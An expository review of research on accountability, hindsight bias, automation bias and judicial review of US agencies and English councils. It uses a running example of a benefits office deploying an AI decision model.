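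Chang, Atanasov and colleagues describe a much longer test in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). In a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, 1,850 people spent ten months estimating the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. They all took a 90-minute course in forecasting. The researchers judged one group on accuracy, one on process, and a hybrid group equally on both. Half of the process score was based on habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. Trained forecasters determined the other half by rating the participants' written reasoning.

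Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives 75% to the outcome that occurs and 25% to the alternative, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap was smaller among individual forecasters. The outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones.

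The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing them, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's explanations. The changes improved readers' accuracy by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. A reviewer who saw only the explanations could easily have preferred the less accurate group, which is a problem for a court that judges an agency by its reasons.

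The tournament does not prove that outcome accountability is better in general. The outcome group received accuracy scores whenever a question closed, while the process group got detailed scores only at the end of the season, so faster feedback may explain some of the outcome group's lead. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that other process rules might have worked better. A group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for its comparison group, but it also received no feedback, and the two groups were not well matched.

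The forecasters also had more than 130 questions with clear answers, while the benefits office rarely learns of its wrong approvals. A reviewer who judged the office on appeals alone would therefore teach it to avoid appeals rather than to make accurate decisions.

Outcome measures can also be manipulated. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, recount that managers at the food company Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose each year, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid early for services. Tetlock and Mellers expect that managers in US intelligence agencies could similarly inflate accuracy scores by having analysts make more easy predictions. They favour experiments with hybrid systems. The tournament gives such systems some support, since its hybrid group was nearly as accurate as the outcome group and its explanations were nearly as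 persuasive as the process group's.

### Reviewers who know how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Participants who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one in three, while those who had read that the British won put it at more than half, although the rest of the passage was the same.

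Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias in judgments of legal blame. One group had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and about three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Another group learned that a flood had occurred, and a majority found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. An attempt to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

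A decision-maker who expects such a reviewer has to consider how each option would look if it went wrong. Suppose the benefits office could adopt a new model that makes 10 mistakes per 100 claims, or keep a customary checklist that makes 15. A reviewer may think the office should have foreseen a mistake by the model, but if the checklist makes one, the office can answer that it did what every other office does. If the office expects blame for half of the model's mistakes but only a fifth of the checklist's, it expects blame for 5 claims per 100 with the model and 3 with the checklist, so the less accurate checklist is safer for the office. Managers in a German public administration reported in a survey that they make defensive decisions of this kind.

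The US rule that courts judge an agency on its original record offers some protection against hindsight, because the agency can point to what it knew and how likely it thought an error was, although the judge usually still knows what happened next.

Pressure from reviewers can also change which mistakes people make without reducing their number. Tetlock and Mellers describe analysts who must decide whether a country is trying to build nuclear weapons. Analysts with equal skill and information will differ in how much evidence they need before raising the alarm. One who fears missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms, and one who fears false alarms will miss more programmes. Accountability can only replace one kind of error with the other unless it improves the analysts' information or how they use it. Similarly, a benefits office that approves every doubtful claim to prevent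 appeals will wrongly reject fewer claims but wrongly approve more.

### Checking a machine's advice

People who rely too heavily on an automated aid may miss a problem because the aid did not report it, or follow the aid's advice although better evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a simulated flight task to test whether accountability reduces it. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors than participants who did not.

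This result is encouraging for a benefits office that wants caseworkers to check its model, but participants could easily compare the aid's advice with the cockpit instruments, while a caseworker who doubts a score of 0.28 may have to spend an hour with the file. The effect probably also depends on what caseworkers have to answer for. If managers count only the number of claims each caseworker closes, accountability gives caseworkers no reason to check the model.

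When an AI assistant writes out its reasons, a caseworker who expects to justify a refusal can either check the argument for mistakes or adopt it as her own. If the assistant is usually right and always fluent, copying its argument is the easier way to prepare for an appeal, and Pasquale fears that Nevada's referees will find it easier.

Overruling an assistant more often can also make decisions worse. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 of 100 cases. If accountable caseworkers correct five of its errors but also overrule ten correct recommendations, claimants receive 15 wrong decisions instead of 10. To find out whether accountability helps, researchers would need to plant errors among good recommendations and count both the bad recommendations people accept and the good ones they reject.

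### Telling designers early or late

Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) tested whether the timing of accountability matters. Participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged the defendant's guilt. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. So did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, because by then accountability could not change how they had taken in the evidence. Participants who knew beforehand did not show this bias.

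Designers of an AI decision system consider much of their evidence before they choose an architecture. If the benefits office knows by then that a tribunal will examine refusals, it can compare the written rules with the model, ask which errors each would make, and decide what to record. If it learns about the tribunal after launch, it has already spent the money and told ministers that the system works. Like the participants who had already marked their answers, it will probably look for reasons why it chose well.

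Early notice of a review may not stop people from defending their first choice. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, all the accountable participants knew about the conversation before they took a position, but those who began by taking a position still defended it. An office could similarly know about a review from the beginning, choose a supplier in the first week and spend the next year justifying the choice. To benefit from early notice, designers would have to consider likely objections while they can still pick another design.

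Late review can also make a bad commitment worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979) in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. This effect may be weaker when the review focuses on how people decide. Patil and colleagues report that this kind of review, called process accountability, has reduced people's tendency to keep investing in a failing choice because of what they have already spent. A reviewer who arrives after launch might therefore get a more honest response by asking how the office monitors errors than by asking whether it was right to buy the system. The experiments did not involve software teams, so these are inferences from how individuals behaved over a few minutes or hours.

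### From participants to agencies

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, which sounds more hopeful than Tetlock's remark that most forms of accountability do not help. Both can be true if researchers have mostly studied the favourable forms, such as an unknown audience that asks politely about reasoning. The reviewers also warn that the findings do not always carry over to public administration. About 83% of the psychological research was done in laboratories, and 73% used student samples.

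Accountability has had mixed effects in experiments with professionals. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, gave professional regulators and students a task with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall and kept them from giving too much weight to the latest evidence. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that was acceptable to the colleagues they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. People who build a public decision system usually have both a case to judge, as the regulators did, and constituencies to please, as the advertising staff did.

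Most participants risked nothing worse than an awkward conversation, whereas an agency can lose a policy that took years to write, and an official can lose a job. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, or make them conform and defend themselves more. The experiments do not show which effect would grow faster as the stakes rise.

Participants in most of these experiments also had to justify their own thinking. An agency can instead have engineers choose the design and lawyers prepare its defence. The engineers may then never feel accountable unless the lawyers' questions reach them before the design is fixed.

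## How the threat of lawsuits has changed rule-making in US agencies

US agencies have written rules for decades knowing that a court may examine their reasons, whereas most participants in the laboratory experiments faced a reviewer once. A rule here is a general regulation, such as a limit on factory emissions. The agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, and then issues the final rule with a long explanation called a preamble. People and companies that the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down. Researchers disagree about whether the threat of lawsuits has improved the rules or mainly made them slower to write.

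### Do agencies reason better?

Supporters of judicial review expect officials to take more care if a court may check their work. Coglianese (2002), in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law*, lists the hoped-for effects as closer attention to the law, better analysis, and more responsiveness to different interests. Responsiveness became more plausible in the 1960s and 1970s, when judges began to let environmental and consumer groups sue agencies, as regulated companies already could. Wagner (2012), in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, writes that judges hoped this would stop industries from capturing the agencies that regulated them. An agency that either side might sue is in a similar position to Tetlock's participants who did not know their listener's politics and looked for objections from both directions.

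Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, observed that lawyers assume a court's ruling controls what the agency does next. They followed cases that federal appeals courts had sent back to agencies in the mid-1980s and found that challengers obtained major changes in the agency's position in about 40% of them. Citing the same study, Daugirdas (2005) reports in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur* that agencies took 17 months on average to resolve a returned case. They finished almost two-thirds within a year, but one in ten was still pending nearly five years later.

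The 40% figure shows that an agency that loses in court can also lose its policy, so agencies have a reason to prepare. The figure is not evidence that they prepare by reasoning better, because Schuck and Elliott studied only what agencies did after a defeat. A direct test of the anticipatory effect would compare rules written under the threat of review with similar rules that no court could review. Coglianese points out that this comparison is difficult because the same requirements tend to apply to all federal agencies at once.

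How much an agency fears a defeat also depends on whether the court strikes down a faulty rule or leaves it in force while the agency repairs its explanation. Since 1993, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of these cases, has used a general test that weighs the seriousness of the fault against the disruption that striking down the rule would cause. Leaving the rule in force makes ambitious rules less risky to attempt, but it also gives agencies less reason to get their explanations right the first time. Daugirdas found that agencies generally responded slowly when the rule stayed in force, and occasionally did not respond at all.

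### From rules to recalls

Critics argue that judicial review has "ossified" rule-making, meaning that agencies take years over major rules or stop writing them. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, wrote in 1992 that agencies were constantly "looking over their shoulders" at the courts when they wrote preambles, answered comments and assembled records. An agency cannot know which of several hundred comments a judge will consider important, so it has a reason to answer them all at length.

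Long records did not guarantee success in court, and Daugirdas describes how some agencies then turned to policy statements, interpretive rules and manuals, which they can issue without inviting comments. These agencies still make policy, but by avoiding the comment process they give the people affected less opportunity to object.

The best-known example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which later lost *State Farm*. In their 1990 book *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that "devastating" court defeats in the early 1970s led the agency to retreat from rule-making. It had put most of its safety standards in place before 1974 and had issued no new ones since 1976. Instead, it ordered more recalls of defective cars, which judges were more willing to uphold.

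A recall corrects a fault in cars already on the road, whereas a rule can make every future car safer, including cars with no defect. If the agency chose recalls because they were easier to defend, even though it thought new standards would save more lives, those choices were defensive decisions as well as avoidance. Mashaw and Harfst cited the agency's own estimate that an early rule on passive restraints, which protect people who do not buckle up, would have saved thousands of lives between 1972 and 1987 if a court had not struck it down. The estimate gives some idea of the stakes, but the agency was not a neutral judge of the harm because it had lost the case.

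### Why the tests found less delay

Coglianese found no sign of a retreat from rule-making in the volume of federal regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the general rules in force, grew from 72,740 pages in 1976 to 132,112 in 1996. The auto safety agency's part grew faster, from 218 pages to 484. The agency's standards added no more than about $200 to the price of an average car before its court defeats in 1972, but nearly $900 by 1984.

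Many lawyers believed that opponents challenged 80% of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules in court. Coglianese traced that number and found no data behind it. He also combined several studies to estimate how often courts block the agency's rules.

| Stage | Share that reaches it from the stage before | Out of 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asks a court to review the rule | 26% | 260 |
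| Appeal judges decide the case | 29% | 75 |
| They do not fully uphold the rule | At most 50% | 38 |
| The defeat seriously obstructs the agency's aims | 14% | 5 |

That is about 0.5% of rules, though this is a rough estimate because the percentages come from different samples. The last percentage comes from *Ossification Revisited* (Jordan 2000), which followed rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back between 1985 and 1995 because of poor reasoning. Agencies eventually carried out their policies in about 80% of these cases. This is compatible with Schuck and Elliott's finding that challengers won major changes in 40% of cases, because they followed many kinds of agency decisions, while Jordan followed only rules. An agency can also make a major change to a rule and still achieve its main aim.

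Other tests have produced similar results. Rossi surveyed decisions of the federal energy regulator and found support only for a weak version of the claim that review harms agencies' work. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee published statistical tests in 2010 and 2012, the second covering the volume and speed of federal rule-making from 1950 to 1990. They did not find that procedural requirements had generally slowed agencies down. Stuart Shapiro compared day care regulation in matched pairs of US states and found that officials in states with burdensome procedures still changed their rules when the political climate favoured change.

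The two sides were partly counting different things. Mashaw and Harfst counted new safety standards, while Coglianese's page count also rises when an agency amends an old standard, as the 1977 order on airbags and automatic belts did. The cost of a car could also have risen after 1974 because carmakers were still phasing in standards from before the retreat. Coglianese's figures therefore show that the agency remained an important regulator, but it may still have stopped attempting new kinds of standard.

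Averages can also hide a delay that affects only a few rules. Richard Pierce, one of the critics, limited the complaint to major rules that depend on complicated science and noted that agencies still issue hundreds of other rules each year quickly and cheaply. Suppose an agency issues 95 routine rules that take one year each and five major rules that would normally take three. If fear of review doubles the time for the major rules from three years to six, the overall average rises only from 1.10 years to 1.25. A researcher might dismiss that increase, even though the five delayed rules could matter more to the public than the other 95.

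Coglianese acknowledges that agencies may win so often because they avoid actions that would expose them to a lawsuit, as the economic models predict. A low rate of defeat therefore does not show that agencies ignore the courts.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that review has paralysed rule-making as a whole, but much weaker on whether review has deterred a few ambitious rules. The second question is more relevant to an agency considering an unfamiliar AI decision system. Such a system is more like a major scientific rule than a routine one, because defending it would depend on complicated technical evidence that judges have rarely seen.

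### Who can afford to threaten a lawsuit

The prospect of review can also change a rule's content if some of the people the rule affects are more likely to sue than others. Wagner examined all 90 standards that the Environmental Protection Agency had issued for toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and cement making. The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, generally requires existing plants to emit no more than the average of the best-performing 12% in their industry. Only seven of the 90 standards (8%) led to a court judgment.

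These seven cases support the view that courts protect the public. Environmental groups brought six of them and won five. In the main challenges, they raised 23 legal claims and won ten, eight of which concerned the agency's reading of the statute. In 2007, judges criticised the agency for repeating an approach they had already rejected.

The court victories had less effect on air quality. When Wagner published her study, the agency had finished fixing only one of the five standards that judges had sent back, which took ten years. In three cases the court had struck down the standard entirely, which left those industries with no federal limits on toxic emissions until the agency wrote new ones. The strongest rulings also came after the agency had finished about 90% of its standards, too late to influence how it wrote them.

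Wagner is mainly concerned with the 83 standards that never led to a judgment. She found no sign that environmental groups were satisfied with them. A lawyer for one group told her that the group lacked the resources to challenge more standards and chose its cases by roughly estimating the health benefits and the chance of winning. Public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the standards. The lack of comments weakens any later lawsuit because a group usually cannot raise an objection in court unless someone has already raised it with the agency.

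Industry took part much more heavily. Wagner argues that companies could use the threat of a lawsuit as leverage long before a rule was final. Staff who want to finish a rule have reason to make concessions to whoever seems most likely to sue. If companies are usually the ones who can afford to sue, the rule moves towards their position without a judge reviewing it. The agency weakened its rules in 85% of the changes it made between the proposed and final versions. This was equally true of the standards that reached court and those that did not.

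That percentage fits her explanation but cannot prove it. Some of the weakening may have corrected mistakes, because companies know more than the agency about how their plants work. The count also gives a small change to a reporting form the same weight as a large change to an emission limit. To isolate the effect of the threat, a researcher would have to compare changes that companies requested with a credible threat of litigation to similar changes requested without one. Wagner presents the leverage as a possibility that her data support. She also could not test for delay, since all 90 standards had legal deadlines.

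The agency sometimes chose a legally risky option. Its standard for plywood plants exempted low-risk sites. Internal briefings show that it knew the exemption was legally vulnerable and considered the potential benefits worth the risk. The court unanimously found the exemption "plainly prohibited". Wagner suggests that an agency may accept a likely defeat by environmental groups if the alternative is a longer fight with industry.

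The benefits office in the running example could face a similar imbalance. Suppose it also uses its model to decide which private clinics may assess claimants. A clinic that loses its contract can hire lawyers, but most claimants cannot. The office might then test the model much more carefully for mistakes that hurt clinics than for mistakes that hurt claimants, even if both have the same right to sue.

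### When a good analysis helps in court

US agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their most expensive rules in a document called a regulatory impact analysis. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required it in the hope that agencies would compare their options before choosing one. Critics say that agencies often choose first and write the analysis later to defend the choice. Coglianese cites a team led by Robert Hahn that examined nearly 50 of these analyses. Only about a quarter put numbers on the costs and benefits of different options, so the rest could do little to help officials choose between them.

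In *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2024) asked whether regulatory impact analyses help agencies defend their rules in court. They studied 126 rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. Each rule required or prohibited something, and either had an economic effect of more than $100 million a year or met similar criteria. Trained readers had scored each analysis from 0 to 20 for how well it described the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs, and the average score was 10.7. For 53 of the rules, the readers judged that the agency had explained how the analysis affected its decision. Courts later struck down at least part of 23 rules, or 18%.

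Better analysis on its own was not associated with fewer defeats in court. But among rules where the agency had explained how it used the analysis, each extra point of quality was associated with a risk of defeat about 3.7 percentage points lower. Without an explanation, quality made no detectable difference. Carrigan and colleagues think that an explanation draws the court's attention to the analysis, which helps the agency if the analysis is good and hurts it if the analysis is bad. An explanation clearly raised the predicted risk only when the analysis was very poor, with a score of 5 or less.

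These results rest on few cases. The statistical model had 25 explanatory variables, such as the number of comments and the agency's political leaning, but the data included only 23 defeats. Carrigan and colleagues report similar results without the control variables, which is reassuring. They also counted a rule as surviving if it won in court or if nobody challenged it, so the result combines the risk of being sued with the risk of losing. Agencies were more likely to explain their use of an analysis when it was good, and a well-run agency may produce both better analysis and better rules.

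If the pattern is real, it encourages defensive documentation. An agency with a very weak analysis can reduce its risk by publishing it without saying how the analysis affected its decision. This meets the requirement to analyse and gives a court little reason to look closely. The agency then has less reason to improve the analysis, because its quality hardly affects the outcome. An agency that does explain how it used its analysis has a reason to do it well, although it might have written the explanation after making the choice.

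Agencies also lost less often in court when their rules had longer preambles. Carrigan and colleagues suggest that a longer preamble probably contains a fuller justification. But the result would also fit Stephenson's theory of costly signalling, in which judges respond to visible effort, so a reviewer cannot tell from it whether a longer preamble reflects more thought.

The same problem could arise with an AI decision system. If a law required the benefits office to publish an accuracy test of its model, the office could post a 200-page report and never mention it again. A reviewer would learn more by asking which results led the office to change a threshold, drop an input or keep a caseworker involved, and by checking the answer against dated drafts of the design. If the office knows it will be asked this, it has a reason to run the test while it can still change the system.

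### Environmental impact statements

Environmental impact statements are a clearer case of documents that US agencies write with a court in mind. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires a federal agency to write one before it approves a project that would significantly affect the environment, such as a pipeline or a motorway. The statement must describe the project's effects and the alternatives. The agency does not have to choose the least harmful option, since the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones. Opponents of a project who sue under this law therefore have to challenge the statement or the process behind it, which gives an agency that fears a lawsuit a strong reason to make the statement longer.

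Federal guidelines from 1978 said that an environmental impact statement should normally take fewer than 150 pages. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, reported in 2020 that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Statements that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years.

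Opponents often sue over large projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson studied 355 energy and transport projects with environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018, and reported in 2023 that opponents had sued over 28% of them before construction. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permits, found in 2024 that agencies won about 80% of the National Environmental Policy Act cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. An agency could take this as evidence that long statements hold up in court, or that shorter ones would have been enough.

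These figures are consistent with defensive documentation but do not prove it. A large dam needs a longer statement than a small car park, whether or not anyone might sue. Some of the four and a half years passes while a developer looks for money or changes the route. Writing a statement can also improve a project if officials discover a cheap way to avoid harm. An agency can avoid a full statement by changing the project until its effects are no longer significant, which may benefit the environment and spare the agency years of work. To find out how much of the writing is defensive, researchers would have to compare each project as first proposed with the version the agency approved, and check whether longer statements led to more changes.

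In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and set a normal deadline of two years. If statements become shorter and projects turn out much as before, many of the pages cut were probably there to guard against lawsuits. But the limit does not cover appendices, so an agency worried about being sued can move the same material there.

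The Supreme Court tried to reduce the incentive in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had prepared an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages before approving an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court struck down the approval, in part because the board had not fully examined the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. All eight participating justices voted to reverse that decision, though three gave narrower reasons. The majority held that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects it had no authority over. It also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to include, and said that a flaw in the statement does not always justify blocking the project.

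In his majority opinion in *Seven County*, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that strict rulings had led litigation-averse agencies to take more time and prepare longer environmental impact statements for later projects. If he is right, more lenient review should now make statements shorter. They may not shrink quickly, because a project's backers still lose years if a judge disagrees about what is reasonable, and adding pages is little work by comparison. More lenient review also removes some of the pressure to look for harm. An agency could respond by cutting padding or by cutting the research that would have revealed a problem, and a lower page count would not show which it had done.

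### Does the standard of review matter?

In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court assumed that agencies will behave differently if judges defer to them more. Deference means a court accepts an agency's reasonable answer even if the judges would have chosen another. For 40 years under *Chevron* (1984), US courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

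*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) tested whether standards of deference affect how often agencies win in court. Stiglitz used language models, checked against the work of legal experts, to analyse about 500,000 published Supreme Court and federal appeals court cases since 1875. He compared an early period in which courts mostly decided legal questions for themselves, a middle period after 1937 with some deference, and the *Chevron* period. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the law became more deferential.

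An earlier study seems to contradict this. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker examined more than 1,500 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the court applied *Chevron* than when it did not. But judges had some choice about whether to apply it. A judge who already agreed with the agency could cite *Chevron*, while one who disagreed could find the statute clear. Some of the difference might therefore come from judges' choices about when to apply the doctrine rather than from its effect on their decisions.

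Stiglitz's comparison has the opposite weakness, which he acknowledges. Agencies may respond to a more deferential standard by taking greater legal risks. Suppose an agency wins 70% of its cases with cautious readings of the law. A more deferential standard would raise this to 85%, so the agency tries bolder readings until it is back at 70%. Its policies have changed a great deal but its win rate has not, so a flat win rate is poor evidence that agencies ignore the standard of review. Stiglitz calculates best-case and worst-case limits for such problems, although he accepts that some may be impossible to resolve.

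Stiglitz prefers a different explanation, that courts have too little time to reconsider most cases from the beginning and so tend to defer whatever the formal standard is. In the few cases that judges care about, he argues, the standards are flexible enough to allow the result they want. He suggests studying changes in the courts' capacity instead, such as the increases in law clerks in 1930 and in judgeships in 1978. If he is right, an agency should worry less about the wording of the standard than about whether a judge will have the time and interest to look closely.

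After *Loper Bright*, courts still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices under the deferential test from *State Farm*. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, writes that it remains unsettled how and when courts should apply this test. He warns that judges may be too hard on agencies and replace their policy judgments with their own, or may turn to the test too early.

When a US agency plans an AI system to decide claims, it can expect a court to decide for itself now whether the statute allows software to refuse a claim at all, and detailed technical records will not settle that question. The cut-off for refusals is more likely to count as a policy choice, which a court may accept if the agency gives good reasons. An agency that expects this has grounds to ask its lawyers whether the statute allows automated refusals before it buys anything, and to have its engineers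 record their reasons for the cut-off while they are still choosing it.

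## How courts and appeals affect offices that decide individual cases

A rule-making agency may spend years on one decision that well-funded opponents then challenge in court. A benefits or housing office makes thousands of smaller decisions under rules written by others, often with little time for each file. Judges and tribunals see only a few of these decisions, mostly because a claimant had the energy to complain. AI decision systems usually work under similar conditions, so they resemble these offices more than they resemble rule-making agencies. In a human office, though, a court's ruling has to reach every caseworker, whereas an engineer can change all of a program's later decisions at once.

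### English councils under challenge

Platt, Sunkin and Calvo (2009), in *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change*, tested whether legal challenges are associated with better or worse public services. They counted the judicial review claims filed against 149 of the larger English local authorities from 2002 to 2005. The average was about five per authority a year, but some authorities had none and one had 103 in 2002. They measured service quality with the government's Comprehensive Performance Assessment, which gave each authority zero to four stars.

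Their statistical model placed each authority on an underlying scale of performance and controlled for year, type of authority, deprivation and population make-up. Each extra challenge was associated with a score 0.0508 lower on this scale (standard error 0.011). But among authorities with the same number of challenges this year, each extra challenge in the rise since last year was associated with a score 0.0316 higher (standard error 0.013). Both effects are small. The three-star band is about 3.4 points wide, so ten extra challenges correspond to about a seventh of its width.

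Platt and colleagues interpret the negative coefficient as a sign that poor services attract challenges. Authorities with more challenges also had more complaints to the local government ombudsman. The number of law firms doing publicly funded work nearby did not predict challenges once the researchers controlled for local population, which counts against the view that lawyers looking for work create litigation. They interpret the positive coefficient as a sign that the shock of facing more challenges than usual leads an authority to improve. If litigation merely drained resources, they argue, an increase could only make performance worse.

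The coefficients support a weaker conclusion. Suppose three councils differ only in how many challenges they face.

| Challenges last year | Challenges this year | Combined effect on the performance scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −0.51 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.25 |

The council whose challenges rose from five to ten scores better than the one that had ten in both years, but worse than the one that had five in both years. A rise therefore went with better scores only in comparison with councils that had just as many challenges this year and more last year. The sudden rise may have helped the first council, or the problems behind last year's challenges may still have been holding the second back. Litigation may also take staff away from services, which the figures do not rule out.

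Platt and colleagues are also cautious about claiming causation. They warn that some other factor could have increased both challenges and scores, and that nobody knows how long a challenge takes to change an authority's systems. They call their findings "highly suggestive".

They also acknowledge that the star ratings have been heavily criticised. Other researchers had found that authorities could manipulate the scores, that such composite measures were unstable, and that these audits directed staff's attention towards central government instead of the public. The ratings partly reward good internal procedures, so an authority that reacted to lawsuits by tightening its paperwork might gain a star without making better decisions about the people it serves.

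### What happens after a judgment

The researchers also conducted 42 interviews, mostly with council officers. Several interviewees described a 2003 court ruling against the London Borough of Hillingdon. The council had misunderstood its duties to young people who had come to Britain alone as asylum seekers and whom it had looked after as children. The court held that the council had to keep supporting them until they were 21, or longer if they stayed in full-time education.

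Central government paid for these services, and councils said the money was not enough. Many responded with defensive documentation, recording claimants under the section of the Children Act that carried the stronger duty, without significantly changing the service they received. One council lawyer said it would be foolish not to reclassify most of them, because a local law firm would otherwise cause difficulty later. The ruling also led councils to lobby hard for more funding.

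A 2005 judgment against Caerphilly council in Wales seems to have changed practice more. The council had failed in its duties to a boy who had left a young offender institution and would not cooperate with council staff. The judge criticised a culture of leaving families out of decisions and set out in detail what councils had to do, including recording what they had tried and why it had failed. Officials found the ruling harsh, and morale suffered. But they later told Platt and colleagues that the ruling had a "massive effect" and had made plans for young people's care more robust. That is the officials' own assessment, and more robust plans may not have improved young people's lives.

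The clearest sign that the prospect of review changed how offices worked came from a London borough that reorganised its work to bring lawyers into initial decisions. The lawyers could then spot legal problems before a claimant did, and the borough appears to have faced less litigation afterwards. Review also took up staff time, and a county council lawyer said that even a threat of judicial review could occupy two or three social workers who would otherwise be working on child protection.

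Councils must have reasons besides money for responding to judicial review, because English courts seldom order compensation in these cases and usually trust a public body to respect a declaration that it acted unlawfully. The socio-legal scholar Simon Halliday wrote that judicial review "hardly functions as a sanction". Most of the officials interviewed said they followed judgments because it was the right thing to do, although few would tell a researcher otherwise. Some welcomed judgments because a clear ruling saved them from agonising over each case or gave them an argument for a larger budget.

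### Halliday's conditions

Halliday's 2004 book examined why officials keep making unlawful homelessness decisions even though courts can review them. He did his fieldwork in three local authorities, Timbergreens, Muirfield and Eastbank (*Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law by Simon Halliday*, a 2006 review of the book).

He concluded that judgments shape routine decisions only under demanding conditions. Housing officers have to know what the courts have said, care about following it, and be able to apply it to a new case. The office must also give the law enough weight against its budget, its targets and its own ideas of who deserves help. The law has to be clear and consistent enough to follow. The Hillingdon ruling met most of these conditions, since the councils understood it and many wanted to comply, but budget pressure discouraged compliance.

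A later study of British housing officers shows how the wording of a law affects these conditions. English homelessness law gives priority to people who are "vulnerable", a concept officers must interpret. Hunter, Bretherton and Halliday (2016), in *Legal Compliance in Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argue that a simple provision is easier to learn and requires no legal skill. Officers are also less likely to resist a provision that does not offend them and that they can tolerate in their daily work.

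The benefits office could satisfy some of these conditions more easily with software. If a tribunal rules that the office must count a certain illness as a disability, an engineer can add the rule to the program the same afternoon, and no caseworker has to remember it. A ruling that the office must consider how far pain limits a person's life is much harder to implement. Somebody has to decide what data could represent pain, and the people who understand the ruling may not understand the model. The office might add a field called "pain considered" that doesn't affect the score, much as the councils changed a label without changing the service.

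### What claimants and public bodies gain

Critics of judicial review often say that a claimant's victory is hollow because the public body can correct its procedure and make the same decision again. Bondy, Platt and Sunkin (2015), in *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review*, examined what happened after 502 judgments in England and Wales between July 2010 and February 2012. Claimants won at least part of their case in 44% of these judgments. The researchers sent questionnaires to claimants' solicitors and received replies about 198 cases.

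When public bodies reconsidered decisions that a court had found unlawful, they often decided in the claimant's favour. The most common practical gains for claimants were receiving or keeping a service, or getting a decision the public body had been putting off. Some claimants felt more confident in the legal system, while others were stressed and frustrated, especially if they had lost.

The law became clearer for public bodies and, according to many of the lawyers, their procedures improved. Solicitors often said that even failed challenges had improved services. Bondy and colleagues concluded that public bodies had generally engaged with the problems a case raised and had not been wholly defensive.

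These findings rely largely on the memories of lawyers who had represented one side. The researchers searched legal publications and the internet to check claims such as a change of policy. They received only 52 replies from lawyers for public bodies, which had won 38 of those cases, a much higher proportion than in the full set. The Public Law Project, a charity that works to widen access to judicial review, published the study and took part in it. A fresh decision in the claimant's favour is good evidence that review can correct a mistake, but it does not show whether the office decided the next claim differently.

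### A random test of checking decisions

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals allows a stronger research design, because decisions were selected at random for an extra check. The Board hears appeals from veterans whose claims, mostly for disability compensation, the Department of Veterans Affairs has refused. Historically, about 90 judges decided around 50,000 cases a year. Veterans who lose can appeal to a separate court, which may "remand" the case, or send it back for the Board to reconsider.

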